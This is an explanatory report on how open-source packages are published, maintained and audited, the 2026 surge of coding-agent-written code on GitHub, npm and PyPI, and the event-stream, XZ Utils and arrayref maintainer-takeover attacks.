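# Who maintains and audits the flood of low-use software written by AI agents

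## How software is published, depended on and looked after

Programmers build most software out of parts that other people wrote. Someone who needs code to read a spreadsheet or print a date in Spanish rarely writes it from scratch, because somebody else has usually published it already as a package, which is a bundle of code with a name and a version number. Most packages are free to use. Public services called registries store packages and deliver them by name to programmers' tools. npm is the main registry for JavaScript, the language of web pages, and PyPI is the main one for Python. A package's source code is usually kept separately in a repository, an online folder that holds the code and a history of its changes. Many repositories are on GitHub, which also owns npm.

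Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and submit code with little or no human help between steps. They now produce packages, repositories and web applications faster than people can review them, and most of this software has few users and often a single owner. The arrangements for looking after software developed long before these agents existed, when the person who wrote a package knew what was in it and, at least for a while, answered email about it.

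### One small package

An invented example shows how a package is usually published. Ana, a web developer, writes forty lines of JavaScript that turn "2026-03-04" into "4 March 2026", and decides to share them as a package called plain-dates. According to npm's *Creating and publishing unscoped public packages*, she needs an account and either a second login check, such as a code from her phone, or an access token that lets her skip that check. She then types one command to publish the package, and anyone can install it.

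The guide lists no step at which someone at npm reads the code. It also describes a slower route, staged publishing, in which an automated system can upload the package but a maintainer must approve it before it goes public. The maintainer belongs to the same project, so if Ana works alone, she approves her own work.

A developer cannot change a package version after publishing it on npm. If version 1.0.0 contains a mistake, she has to publish the correction as a new version, such as 1.0.1, and nobody can ever reuse the number 1.0.0 for that package name. Only an account with publishing rights to the package can issue the new version.

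Ben, whom Ana has never met, maintains a larger package called calendar-kit. He lists plain-dates among its dependencies, the packages it needs to work. A clinic's developer then builds an appointment site with calendar-kit. The site depends directly on calendar-kit and indirectly on plain-dates. The developer may never learn that plain-dates exists, because the install command downloads every package on Ben's list and everything those packages depend on in turn.

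Dependency trees grow quickly. In *The Dependency Avalanche*, Voss installed Express, a popular package for building web servers, in an empty folder. Express lists 28 dependencies, and the full tree came to 65 packages. *Why npm dependency trees are so big* (Nesbitt, 2026) repeats an older estimate that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Nesbitt, a developer who studies registries, attributes the size of the trees to a design choice about how npm handles version conflicts. When two packages in a Ruby program require incompatible versions of a third, installation stops with an error that names them, users complain, and the maintainers have to resolve the conflict. npm normally installs both versions, so nothing breaks and nobody has much reason to look at what has accumulated.

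Until recently, npm automatically ran the install scripts of every direct and indirect dependency. An install script is a set of commands meant to finish a package's setup, and Nesbitt (2026) points out in *npm's defaults are bad* that very few packages need one. In the clinic's case, a script by Ana would have run on the developer's computer, with the developer's access to files and passwords, before the site had shown a single page. An attacker exploited this behaviour by adding a new dependency to a release of axios, a real package. The dependency's install script planted a remote-control program.

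Version 12 of npm, released in July 2026, blocks install scripts from dependencies unless the project explicitly allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). This removes one way for attackers to run code, but the clinic's site still runs Ana's code every time it prints a date.

Two years later Ana changes career. She makes no announcement, and her old email address lapses. Plain-dates is now an orphaned package, which means it is still available but has no active maintainer. It would have stayed available even if Ana had removed herself as a collaborator, because according to npm's *Unpublishing packages from the registry*, removing all of a package's collaborators does not unpublish it.

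npm also restricts deletion once other packages depend on one, and it has a reason to. In March 2016 a developer in a dispute over a name withdrew 273 packages at once. Among them was left-pad, a tiny utility for lining up text, and npm saw hundreds of failures per minute as projects that depended on it, many of them indirectly, could no longer find it. The restriction protects the clinic from a sudden deletion. It also keeps unattended code on offer indefinitely, usually with nothing to mark it as such. Nesbitt, in *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die*, uses the term "ghost maintainer" for an owner like Ana, who has left without archiving the repository, so that no filter for closed projects picks it up.

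### Writing, reviewing, maintaining, auditing

Ana wrote plain-dates and maintained it for two years. Nobody reviewed or audited it. Different people write, maintain, review and audit software, at different times and with money from different sources, though people often group all four jobs together as "looking after" software.

Writing is the production of the code itself, by volunteers, employees or, more and more, coding agents.

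A project reviews a change before accepting it, and on GitHub this normally happens in a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the project. An outsider copies the repository, edits the copy and opens the request. The reviewer then sees the altered lines, the results of automated tests and a discussion thread, according to GitHub's *Pull requests*. Merging the request makes the change part of the project's own code. A sole owner can skip these steps and add changes directly. Larger projects typically have a small group of trusted contributors who decide which changes to accept. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarises a warning from six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery that AI tools are sending this group more to read. They accept that the quality of AI submissions may improve, but a person still has to assess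 the added volume.

Maintenance starts at release and has no natural end. It means answering reports, keeping up with changes in dependencies and issuing new versions. A maintainer is a person or group with the authority to change and publish a package. OpenSSF is an industry foundation for open-source security, and its *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures with Open Source Software* says that maintainers are usually the ones who merge pull requests and control what goes into a release. Merging and publishing are separate powers because merging requires an account with rights over the repository and publishing requires one with rights at the registry.

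One person very often holds both. Open Source Security (2025) examined a catalogue of 11.8 million open-source projects and found that about 7 million had a single maintainer; the catalogue gave no number for another 4 million. Even among the roughly 13,000 npm packages with more than a million downloads in a month, about half had one maintainer. About 900,000 people look after npm's roughly 4 million single-maintainer packages, so one departure can leave several unattended.

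An audit is a deliberate search of finished software for flaws or harmful code. An auditor examines the whole program, including its dependencies if the budget allows, whereas a reviewer examines a single change. Anyone may audit a public package without asking permission. Security researchers, large users and hired firms do, but mostly on well-known software. *Weekend at Bernie's* (Nesbitt, 2026) estimates that, for most of the past decade, almost no one was willing to audit a 200-line utility from 2017. AI models have since made the search itself very cheap.

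Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* reports on a mid-2024 survey of more than 400 open-source maintainers, in which 60% described themselves as unpaid hobbyists. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* breaks the answers down: 44% of respondents were unpaid but would have liked to be paid, 16% were unpaid and preferred that, 24% maintained software as part of a salaried job, and 25% had some income from donation programmes.

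In the same survey, 53% of paid maintainers had several people review changes, compared with 27% of unpaid ones, according to *Survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior*. Tidelift has a commercial interest in this finding because its business is paying maintainers on behalf of companies. Pay may not be what causes the gap, since companies probably prefer to pay for projects that already have several people working on them.

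Donations to maintainers are small on average. GitHub's *$100 million for open source* reports that GitHub Sponsors, a scheme for paying maintainers directly, has channelled more than $100 million to over 70,000 people and organisations since 2019. Split evenly, that would give each about $1,400 over seven years. Donations also do not reliably pay for upkeep. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026), a study of PyPI, cites earlier research in which they did not consistently lead to more development activity. Sponsors can point to a new feature more easily than to long-term maintenance, whose effects are diffuse and hard to measure. *Accountability in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2026) records a workshop whose participants were still asking which kinds of funding could support such maintenance and what maintainers are accountable for.

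Audits have separate funding. GitHub gives grants for them through its Secure Open Source Fund, and its *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* announced a joint commitment of $12.5 million with Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google and OpenAI, to go through the Linux Foundation. Such money seems unlikely to reach a package like plain-dates unless someone notices how much depends on it.

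### What counts as low use

Low-use software is any package, application or extension with few users or dependents. There is no agreed threshold for "few", so a claim about low-use software is hard to interpret unless it states the threshold it uses. The three usual measures of use also count different things.

Download counts measure how often a file is fetched. The clinic's test server may fetch plain-dates every time the developer changes a line, so one project can produce thousands of downloads, while a company that keeps its own copy produces one. GitHub stars are bookmarks, so they measure attention, and hardly anyone visits the page of a package that was installed three levels down in a dependency tree.

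A package's dependents are the other packages or repositories that list it as a dependency. Counting them misses private software. npm once illustrated this with an imaginary consultancy that had built its applications on a package for years without ever showing up as a dependent. The count can also be meaningless. Willison's *16 items tagged “npm”* recounts how a group made up mostly of students published a package that depended on every other package on npm, which gave all 2.5 million packages a dependent overnight.

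Suppose plain-dates has three stars, one direct dependent (calendar-kit) and 200,000 downloads a week. It is low-use by stars and direct dependents, but not by downloads. Measures can disagree just as much for real packages. Nesbitt found tiny npm utilities, such as fast-deep-equal and utils-merge, with three to five million repositories depending on them and no maintainer activity in years.

### From a flaw to a fix

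A security researcher now finds that a malformed date sends plain-dates into an endless loop, so any visitor could freeze the clinic's site. A flaw that an attacker can exploit is called a vulnerability. The customary way to handle one is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer privately and the public learns the details once a fix exists. GitHub's *What to do when you receive a vulnerability report* and the guidance from OpenSSF describe much the same process.

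| Step | Who can take it |
|---|---|
| Report the flaw privately | Anyone, given a working contact |
| Write a fix | Anyone |
| Merge the fix into the repository | A maintainer |
| Publish a corrected version on the registry | An account with publishing rights |
| Request a CVE number | The finder or a maintainer |
| Publish an advisory in the project's repository | A maintainer |
| Install the corrected version | The developer of each program that uses the package |

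A CVE number is a serial number that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. An advisory is a public notice of the flaw that lists the affected versions and the version that fixes it. Tools such as GitHub's Dependabot use advisories to alert developers whose programs contain the affected package, which is how the clinic's developer would first hear of plain-dates. Most security professionals aim to deal with a confirmed flaw within 90 days. If the maintainers never answer, GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities* says the finder may disclose the flaw publicly after some time.

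With Ana gone, the finder can still write the fix and open a pull request. The finder can also get a CVE number. MITRE issues one if no other body is responsible, but that does not commit it to coordinating a fix. However, nobody can merge the pull request, and if only Ana's account had publishing rights, nobody can release version 1.0.1. Once the finder goes public, attackers know about the loop, and the clinic has no corrected version to install.

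Ben could rewrite calendar-kit to work without plain-dates, or publish a repaired copy of plain-dates under a new name, but other people's tools will keep fetching the old package until those people hear of the copy too. Linux distributions, which bundle software into complete operating systems, have packagers who add such repairs themselves. Nesbitt observes that registries like npm have no equivalent role. If instead Ana were still active and Ben had left, and calendar-kit accepted only version 1 of plain-dates, a repair that Ana issued as version 2 would never reach the clinic.

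Nesbitt looked for such cases among 5,874 repositories behind the most downloaded and most depended-on packages of sixteen package managers, and found 110 published advisories with no patched version. In 243 repositories that still looked open, people had submitted pull requests over the past year and nobody had merged any. Of the packages with unresponsive or barely active maintainers, 1,414 had exactly one account with publishing rights. Many people have reason to watch these widely used packages. A flaw in a low-use package can reach fewer programs, but fewer people would notice it, and a lack of reported flaws may only mean that nobody has looked. Maintainers who are still active have a different problem. They told Axios that vague and mistaken AI-written reports were flooding their inboxes, where a genuine one is easy to miss (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*,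 2026).

Very little in this story would change if a coding agent had written the forty lines of plain-dates. npm would have accepted the package on the same terms, and the same steps would have needed a person with the right account. But an agent can produce packages far faster than Ana, and its owner may never have read the code, so even a maintainer who answers the email may be unable to judge the report. *TwoStepDemocracy* (Verlaan and Pouwelse, 2026) argues that the scarce resource is shifting from writing code to coordination, which includes deciding which changes to accept. That leaves the question of whether software with few users and no reviewers fails in new ways that require an AI system somewhere in the chain, or only in the old ways, as plain-dates did, but more often.

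## The growth of npm, PyPI and GitHub in 2026

If agent-written software fails only in the ways plain-dates did, the harm depends on how much of it there is and how many people rely on it. GitHub and the registries count the software reasonably well, but the people who rely on it are much harder to count, and the usual figures mostly measure something else.

### Commits and pull requests

Programmers save sets of changes as commits and send them to GitHub in batches called pushes. GitHub's yearly report on its platform, *Octoverse* (2026), reports 17.9 billion pushes in the twelve months to 30 September 2026. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that this is more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, even after GitHub recalculated the earlier years using its current definitions. Commits rose from 12.9 billion to 34.3 billion in a year, and projects merged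 1.3 billion pull requests. The totals generally include both public and private repositories.

Coding agents wrote the first draft of 17% of GitHub pull requests in March 2026 and of more than 40% in September. They started 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. Rojas (2026) points out in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the true share is probably higher.

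Some of the growth in pull requests with no detected agent presumably came from agents that GitHub missed. By a rough calculation, there were about 90 million such pull requests in March, if agents started about 18 million and those were 17% of the total. In September there were as many as 165 million. People are unlikely to have raised their own output by 80% in six months.

GitHub has a commercial interest in these numbers because it sells coding agents. It published them on the day it launched Copilot Fusion, a system that picks AI models for each step of a coding task (Constantin, *GitHub Universe*, 2026). Outside counts also show steep growth. Amplifying, which tracks public repositories, found signs of agents in 32.5% of the pull requests it sampled up to 27 September (*Agent Trends*, 2026). It can exactly count the output of agents that are identifiable by their own accounts or workflows,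 such as Copilot and Devin, but it has to estimate the output of others, including Claude Code, the busiest.

AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covers only a million repositories of critical open-source software and reports a much lower share. Conffab's *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* reports an even lower share for commits.

| Who counted | What they counted | When | Agents' share |
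|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Pull requests, public and private | March 2026 | 17% |
| GitHub | Pull requests, public and private | September 2026 | Over 40% |
| Amplifying | A sample of public pull requests | To 27 September 2026 | 32.5% |
| AI World | Pull requests to critical open-source projects | May 2026 | 10% |
| Conffab | Public commits | March 2026 | About 5% |

AI World's 10% for May is lower than GitHub's 17% for March, although agents' share of all pull requests was rising every month. The methods differ, since AI World looked for agents credited as co-authors, but the gap suggests that agents do proportionally more of their work outside the projects that many people depend on and watch. AI World also found that rejections had fallen relative to acceptances and inferred that quality had not necessarily dropped, but the same pattern would appear if projects had stopped reading pull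 requests carefully.

Most of the agents' work may be in private repositories, where outside auditors cannot see it. Amplifying's figures for one week in late October add up to roughly 2.1 million public agent-started pull requests, or about 9 million a month, while GitHub counted 110 million in September. If both counts are about right, more than nine in ten were in private repositories. Part of the gap could instead come from agents that GitHub can identify and Amplifying cannot.

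Commits are a weaker measure than pull requests. HardverFokusz.hu's *Hatalmasat nőtt a GitHub az AI-forradalom miatt* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives monthly commit totals of 1.4 billion for April, 2.9 billion for August and 7.4 billion for September. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that the September figure is a sixfold rise in a year and that GitHub added 4 million processor cores to cope.

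These monthly totals are hard to reconcile with the yearly one. April, August and September add up to 11.7 billion, which leaves 22.6 billion for the other nine months, an average of 2.5 billion a month and far more than in April. GitHub's engineers published the September count separately from the Octoverse report, and the two probably use different definitions of a commit. Commits have clearly multiplied, but it is uncertain by how much.

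More commits do not necessarily mean proportionally more software. Among repositories created during the year, those with a configuration file for a coding agent averaged eight times as many commits as those without one. Agents may commit more often for the same amount of work, or the busiest developers may be more likely to set up agents. Pull requests are a better guide to the amount of review work, because a person is supposed to read each one. Agents' pull requests take somewhat more work to read, because 87% of them change several files, compared with 79% of other pull requests.

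### New packages on npm

A repository may never become a package that others can install. The most detailed count of packages comes from Socket, a company that keeps a copy of every npm package and sells tools that scan packages for malicious code. *AI Has Taken Over Open Source* (Staltz, 2026) uses Socket's database for two charts of npm's growth and concludes that automated scanning is the only workable defence. Socket benefits if readers accept that conclusion, but the counts are less open to suspicion because npm is public and anyone with enough storage could repeat them.

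One chart shows all packages published each month. The number stayed at about 40,000 from June 2025 until January 2026, then climbed steadily to about 100,000 in May. The other chart groups packages by the month they were created and includes only those with at least 100 weekly downloads, a filter Staltz added to remove fake and dead packages. That number rose from about 3,000 a month in mid-2025 to more than 10,000 in 2026.

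The two charts may not count the same things, so dividing one by the other may not give a meaningful ratio. The filtered chart includes each package once, in the month it first appeared. The chart of all packages shows what developers "published" in a month, which could include new versions of old packages. Staltz treats them all as new packages, and the monthly figure is about the right size for that. At 40,000 a month, npm would gain 480,000 packages a year, and it held about 3.5 million in July 2025, according to *Detecting and Characterizing Low and No Functionality Packages in the NPM Ecosystem* (Tevarut, Reid and colleagues, 2025).

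On that reading, about 7.5% of new packages reached 100 weekly downloads in mid-2025 (3,000 out of 40,000), and about 10% did in spring 2026 (10,000 out of 100,000). If low use means fewer than 100 downloads a week, npm was gaining about 37,000 low-use packages a month before the surge and about 90,000 by the end of it. If the chart of all packages includes updates, both counts are too high and the percentages are too low. The figures for the last month are also uncertain, because Staltz made the chart in mid-May, before the month ended.

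The rise from 7.5% to 10% is a little surprising, because the share of packages with some use should have fallen if agents were only adding junk. However, 100 downloads a week is a low threshold, and the filter is biased towards recent packages because it seems to use current downloads. A package that had thousands of users in 2016 and has none now drops out of the 2016 count. So when Staltz says that npm never reached 10,000 "real and reusable" packages a month in its earlier boom, the comparison is between this year's new packages and only those from the boom that still pass the filter.

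### Dashes in README files

To estimate how many of the new packages AI had written, Staltz searched their README files (the pages that describe a package to its users) for em dashes, the long dashes that current AI models use unusually often. About 5% of packages had one in their README before 2026, and about 30% did by May.

At the old rate of 5%, 5,000 out of 100,000 packages would have an em dash in their READMEs. About 30,000 did, which is 25,000 more than expected. Estimates of how many READMEs were AI-written range widely because nobody has measured how often AI models use the dash on npm. The table assumes that people kept using it at the 5% rate.

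| If this share of AI-written READMEs contains an em dash | AI wrote this many of the 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 100% | About 26,000 |
| 75% | About 36,000 |
| 47% | About 60,000 |
| 30% | All of them |

The third row matters most for Staltz's claim that AI is more than doubling the number of packages per month. Em dashes in READMEs are enough to attribute at least about 26,000 packages a month to AI, while monthly output had grown by 60,000. AI could account for the whole increase if slightly under half of its READMEs contain an em dash, which seems plausible but remains an assumption.

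This method can overestimate or underestimate the share of packages written by AI. People use em dashes too, and a programmer who wrote all the code by hand may still ask an AI model for the README. However, agents were already in use in 2025, so the earlier 5% probably includes some of their work, and many AI-written packages have a README without em dashes or no README at all. One person who publishes thousands of packages from the same template could also shift a month's share. The sudden rise is still hard to explain without AI, since people do not normally change their punctuation in a few months.

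### Releases on PyPI

The evidence for Python is weaker. *PyPI packages are increasing rapidly* (2026), an analysis by a developer who is building a malware detector, reports that the number of packages published per week has grown 30% since 2025 and attributes the growth to AI. But its chart counts new versions, so a package that issues ten corrections in a week adds ten to the count. The 30% figure does not show how many new Python packages there are, and it cannot be compared with npm's rise from 40,000 to 100,000.

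A few projects publish so often that they distort version counts. One package, esdd-client, released 389 versions on 3 March 2026 and 392 the next day. The analysis calls this abusive but gives no evidence that agents were responsible. An ordinary script that publishes a version after every change could produce the same pattern, and nine of the fifteen busiest cases listed date from 2025. Whatever the cause, PyPI has to store and deliver all these files, and the non-profit foundation behind it depends on donations.

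### What a download count includes

Socket's threshold for a "real" package is based on downloads, as are most claims about low use. npm's *numeric precision matters* (2014) explains that the registry counts every successful delivery of a package file. The total includes downloads by automated servers like the clinic's test server, robots that fetch every package for analysis, and mirrors, which are servers that keep copies of the registry. npm advised readers to treat the numbers as a rough guide to popularity and never as a number of users.

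A new package can therefore reach 100 downloads without any users. In *So 2 days ago I published my first npm package*, a question from 2022, a programmer reported 111 downloads of a package with a blank README that they had mentioned to nobody. Mirrors normally download each version once, around the day it comes out, and npm said that dozens of servers did this. A package that releases several versions a week could then stay above Socket's threshold indefinitely. If agents publish updates more often than people do, mirrors copying those updates may account for some of the growth from 3,000 to 10,000 packages.

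Local copies make a package look less used than it is. When a developer installs the same version twice, the second copy usually comes from a cache on the same computer, so npm doesn't record the second install.

Anyone can also inflate the figures on purpose. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) describe two field experiments, begun in 2023, that tested whether false popularity attracts real users. In one, they arranged extra GitHub stars for 100 new Python packages chosen at random from 622, and bought 50 more stars for each of 25 of those packages. In the other, they used a script to raise the median download count of a random set of packages from about 20 to 100. Three months later, they detected no effect on other people's downloads in either experiment.

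That is mildly reassuring about attackers who fake popularity, though Shen and Sood warn that a larger push might work, and that their test could not detect a single company adopting a harmful package. The download figures are still a concern, because a simple script multiplied a package's downloads by five, and Staltz accepts that some of npm's recent spike may come from attempts to game the system. The experiments also predate current coding agents, which choose many packages for developers.

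### Small packages with many users

People can easily mistake a small package for a little-used one. Tevarut and colleagues classed 577 of the 3,220 npm packages they examined (17.9%) as trivial, meaning that they had at most 35 lines of code and a cyclomatic complexity of at most 10, or roughly, few points where execution can branch. At 40 lines, plain-dates would be slightly too long to count as trivial.

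Of the trivial packages, 12.3% had more than a million downloads a month, while about 72% had 1,000 or fewer. The 12.3% figure cannot hold for npm as a whole. Scaled up to 3.5 million packages, it would mean about 77,000 trivial packages with more than a million monthly downloads, but Open Source Security found only about 13,000 npm packages of any size at that level, so the sample must contain far too many popular packages. It still includes about 70 very heavily used tiny packages, which shows that size can't be used to judge importance.

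Tevarut and colleagues found a negligible difference in the number of known vulnerabilities between trivial and larger packages. A few trivial packages had more than 100, which presumably come from their dependencies, since 35 lines of code could hardly contain them all. An auditor who skipped short packages would miss these vulnerabilities.

### Deployed, abandoned or harmful

Counts of packages and repositories do not measure how much of the new software is used. A package on npm may have no users, while a private repository that appears in no registry may contain the software that runs a company's payroll. GitHub's totals count an abandoned weekend experiment the same way as a hospital's booking system, and EconoTimes notes that they do not measure the software's quality or usefulness.

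Abandonment takes time to show, and most of npm's extra packages are less than a year old. Ana, for example, maintained plain-dates for two years before she left. The owners of the newer packages may still be working on them, or may have forgotten them the day after an agent published them. A package with no recent releases could also be finished and working well. Socket's filter removes a neglected package and a useful one with thirty loyal users for the same reason.

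The totals also include harmful packages. npm's *Numerically Precise Metrics* reports that the registry once cut its published total by about 2%, after deleting a large batch of spam packages that the old method still counted. Malicious packages are harder to remove from the count because somebody first has to recognise them, and according to the PyPI analysis, vibe-coded packages make this more difficult. Many of them build code as text and then run it, or store code in a scrambled form for no clear reason. Malware does the same to hide its purpose, so the detector raises false alarms. A person then has to read each flagged package to tell whether it is malicious or just badly written, and there are more such packages to read every week.

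## Maintainer takeovers: event-stream, XZ Utils and arrayref

Malware scanners catch a suspicious new package more easily than a malicious update to an old one that thousands of projects already install. In a maintainer takeover, an attacker gains the authority to publish such an update by winning trust, adopting the package, impersonating its maintainer or stealing credentials. Three well-documented cases are event-stream (2018), XZ Utils (2024) and arrayref (August 2026). All three packages were widely used, and people wrote them long before coding agents existed.

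### event-stream

Dominic Tarr wrote event-stream, an npm package for handling data as it arrives, in 2011. He soon replaced it with packages he liked better, but it later became popular because a common build tool used it in its examples. In the Changelog interview *The insider perspective on the event-stream compromise*, Tarr describes his maintenance of it as "basically ignoring it". He had more than 400 packages on npm and had made no feature changes to event-stream in five years. When a stranger wrote to say that the package had been useful and offered to spend a few hours a week on it, Tarr, who had never received such an offer before, accepted at once.

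According to the timeline in Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018), Tarr gave full publishing rights to the stranger, who used the name right9ctrl and began with harmless improvements in early September 2018. On 9 September right9ctrl released a version that depended on flatmap-stream, a month-old package from another unknown account. That package was also harmless until 5 October, when a new version with malicious code appeared. From then on, any fresh install of the 9 September release of event-stream included the malicious code.

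The code did nothing on most computers. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), it targeted the developers of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, and altered the app they were building so that it would steal the keys of customers with more than 100 bitcoin. The malicious code got into several released versions of Copay.

Nobody had to approve right9ctrl's releases. A reader of flatmap-stream's source code would have found nothing wrong, because the malicious code was only in the compressed copy that npm delivered, which people rarely read.

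The first clue came on 29 October, when a developer reported that nodemon, a popular tool that relied on event-stream, was printing a warning about an outdated encryption function. Three weeks later another developer worked out that the cause was probably an attack, and asked publicly on event-stream's page why right9ctrl had access. Tarr could not remove the malicious version because he had given up his access to event-stream, which seemed to be in good hands. Soon after the handover he had also given up about 340 old packages, telling npm it was for his mental health. npm took the malicious code down on 26 November, 52 days after it appeared. Snyk thinks it would have stayed hidden for much longer without the warning in nodemon, although 62 people had signed up for notifications of changes to event-stream.

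### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of file-compression tools used throughout Linux. Lasse Collin had maintained it since the 2000s as an unpaid hobby. On several Linux distributions, the program that handles remote logins loads part of XZ indirectly, so a backdoor in XZ could let an attacker run commands on a server without a password.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how someone using the name Jia Tan gained control of the project. Tan's first patch, in October 2021, added a file of editor settings. Later patches fixed a build problem and added safety checks and tests, and they look fine even in retrospect. Collin had merged four of Tan's patches by April 2022, when an account named Jigar Kumar began to complain that they were taking too long to be accepted. Another account, Dennis Ens, asked whether the Java version of XZ still had a maintainer.

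Collin replied in June that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that he hand over part of the project. Neither account seems to have existed anywhere else, and both were probably fakes created to push Collin into sharing control. By the end of the month, Collin was describing Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

Tan was merging changes directly by December 2022, fourteen months after the first patch, and published a release in March 2023. As The Intercept (2024) reported, a co-maintainer could add code without anyone's approval. Tan also gained control over some of the channels that might have carried a warning. Messages to the project's bug-report address now went to both maintainers, and Tan changed the settings of a Google service that automatically tests open-source code so that its findings went to Tan.

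The first release containing the backdoor came out on 24 February 2024. Tan had hidden most of the backdoor in test files, which nobody had much reason to read, and put the code that activated it in the release file but not in the public repository. In early March, people noticed that it was causing memory errors in Red Hat's distributions. Tan responded with a supposed fix and then a second release, which also contained the backdoor. Meanwhile, Tan and other accounts pressed Linux distributions to adopt the new versions.

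Andres Freund found the backdoor while investigating why remote logins on a test version of Debian were using so much processor time. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) measured a failed login at 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3, and traced the delay to XZ. In his message to a public security list, Freund said he was not a security researcher. Debian withdrew the release on 28 March, after 33 days. By then it had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux distributions, but the outcome could have been much worse if the investigation had taken longer or the backdoor had slowed logins less.

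### arrayref

arrayref is a tiny utility on crates.io, the registry for the Rust programming language, and its only owner is the developer David Roundy. Like plain-dates, it is popular by some measures and obscure by others. ecosyste.ms' *arrayref*, a catalogue entry from before the attack, lists about 150 million downloads but only 85 GitHub stars and 54 commits, with the last release more than a year old. Roundy may not have been watching it closely. The README of Google's modified copy says that the owner had not responded to a proposal to make the same changes in the original.

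On 20 August 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of arrayref from Roundy's account. Writing for Rust's security team, Goregaokar (2026) said in *Supply chain attack on arrayref* that Roundy was probably not acting maliciously and that someone had likely compromised Roundy's computer or credentials.

The attacker impersonated David Tolnay, a well-known and trusted Rust maintainer, to publish a package other than arrayref. Likhith (2026), in *Rust Supply-Chain Attack*, an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, describes an account created that morning whose name differed from Tolnay's by one letter. The attacker used it to publish proc-macro1, a copy of Tolnay's package proc-macro2. The copy was clean at first, but an update at 07:11 UTC added code that downloaded malware. Four minutes later, the poisoned version of arrayref appeared. Its own code was unchanged, but it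 now depended on proc-macro1.

The attacker then marked the five previous versions of arrayref as withdrawn. Projects could still use them, but Rust's build tool warned developers to consider updating, and the only recent version left was the malicious one. Developers who updated installed a program that, according to Wiz's *arrayref and other rust crates hijacked in supply chain attack*, collected saved browser logins and let the attacker run further commands.

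Accounts of the discovery differ. Goregaokar credits Nextron Systems, a security company, and says the team received a report about proc-macro1 at 07:15, the same minute the poisoned arrayref came out. Likhith says the first report came at 07:54, from a developer who had followed the warning and installed the bad version. crates.io removed the poisoned arrayref at 08:41, after 86 minutes. The attacker had poisoned two more of Roundy's packages in the same way, and they stayed up for 90 and 107 minutes.

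### Trust in a name

| | event-stream | XZ Utils | arrayref |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the attacker got authority to publish | Offered to help a tired owner | Contributed for over a year while other accounts pressed the owner to share control | Probably compromised the owner's computer or credentials |
| What gave the attack away | A warning in another program | Slow logins | A security company's report, or an infected developer's |
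| Time from harmful release to withdrawal | 52 days | 33 days | 86 minutes |

The attackers got in by different routes, but none of them had to persuade the software's users. When Tarr handed over event-stream, 3,931 other packages depended on it. Their maintainers had at some point decided that Tarr's code was good enough, and after the handover they were relying on right9ctrl's code without having made a new decision. Developers' tools fetch a package by its name, so whoever takes over the name inherits the trust that the previous owner earned.

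The same would happen in the earlier clinic example if Ana had given plain-dates to a friendly stranger before she changed career, and if calendar-kit accepted any version 1 release. The clinic's developer would install the stranger's code, under the old name, the next time they updated the site. Ben would have had no part in the handover and might never hear of it.

Lockfiles weaken this inheritance. A lockfile records the exact versions that a project last used, so that the next installation fetches the same ones. RustSec's *arrayref 0.3.10 was removed from crates.io due to a malicious dependency* (2026) counts 2,285 downloads of the poisoned version. That was less than a tenth of arrayref's traffic, because most users had older versions in their lockfiles. In effect, they trusted a particular version instead of whatever was released under arrayref's name. But a project that never updates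 also misses security fixes, and the attacker's false withdrawals were meant to get these users to update.

Handing a package to a stranger can be reasonable. Tarr wrote in his *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018) that npm developers had commonly shared publishing rights with contributors since the early days, and that this had worked well. The alternative for event-stream was continued neglect. Tarr proposed that users either pay maintainers or help with the maintenance, and he preferred the second. Either might have helped Collin, who had little time and poor health, but money might not have revived Tarr's interest in event-stream, which he had already replaced twice.

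### Packages with few users

All three attackers chose very widely used packages, so the most obvious objection to applying these cases to low-use software is that nobody would bother to attack it. Jia Tan spent more than two years on XZ. An attacker who spent that long on a package with thirty users would get access only to those thirty, most of whom have nothing worth stealing.

The event-stream attack weakens this objection, because the attacker was after the customers of a single app, Copay. Snyk counted about 8 million downloads before the discovery, and nearly all of them were useless to the attacker. An obscure package might have worked as well if Copay's developers had installed it and it ran at the right moment. A low-use package is a sensible target when one of its few users is valuable and the attacker knows who that user is. Nobody else could tell this from the number of downloads.

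Popularity also helped people find the attacks. Many nodemon users saw the odd warning in event-stream before one of them reported it, and XZ had enough users that the backdoor reached one, Freund, who was curious enough to investigate. Such chance discoveries are less likely when software has fewer users.

If each user of a poisoned package has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing something odd in any given week, a package with 10,000 users would produce about one discovery a week. A package with ten users would produce one about every 1,000 weeks, or 19 years. In either case, the harmful code would have had about 10,000 user-weeks to do damage before it was discovered, so having few users would delay discovery without reducing total exposure. The assumption is crude, because the ten users would probably have stopped using the package long before 19 years had passed, and popular packages are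 more likely to have expert users.

Automated scanning could catch malicious code even in a package that nobody uses. If Goregaokar's times are right, somebody reported proc-macro1 within four minutes of the harmful update, which is hardly long enough for a user to find it by chance. But the same attacker also owned two little-known packages, arone and aronenao, which contained malicious code too. Their last versions came out on 18 August, and the Rust team deleted them two days later while cleaning up after the arrayref attack. They were therefore available for at least two days, compared with 86 minutes for the compromised version of the well-known arrayref, though they may have harmed nobody in that time.

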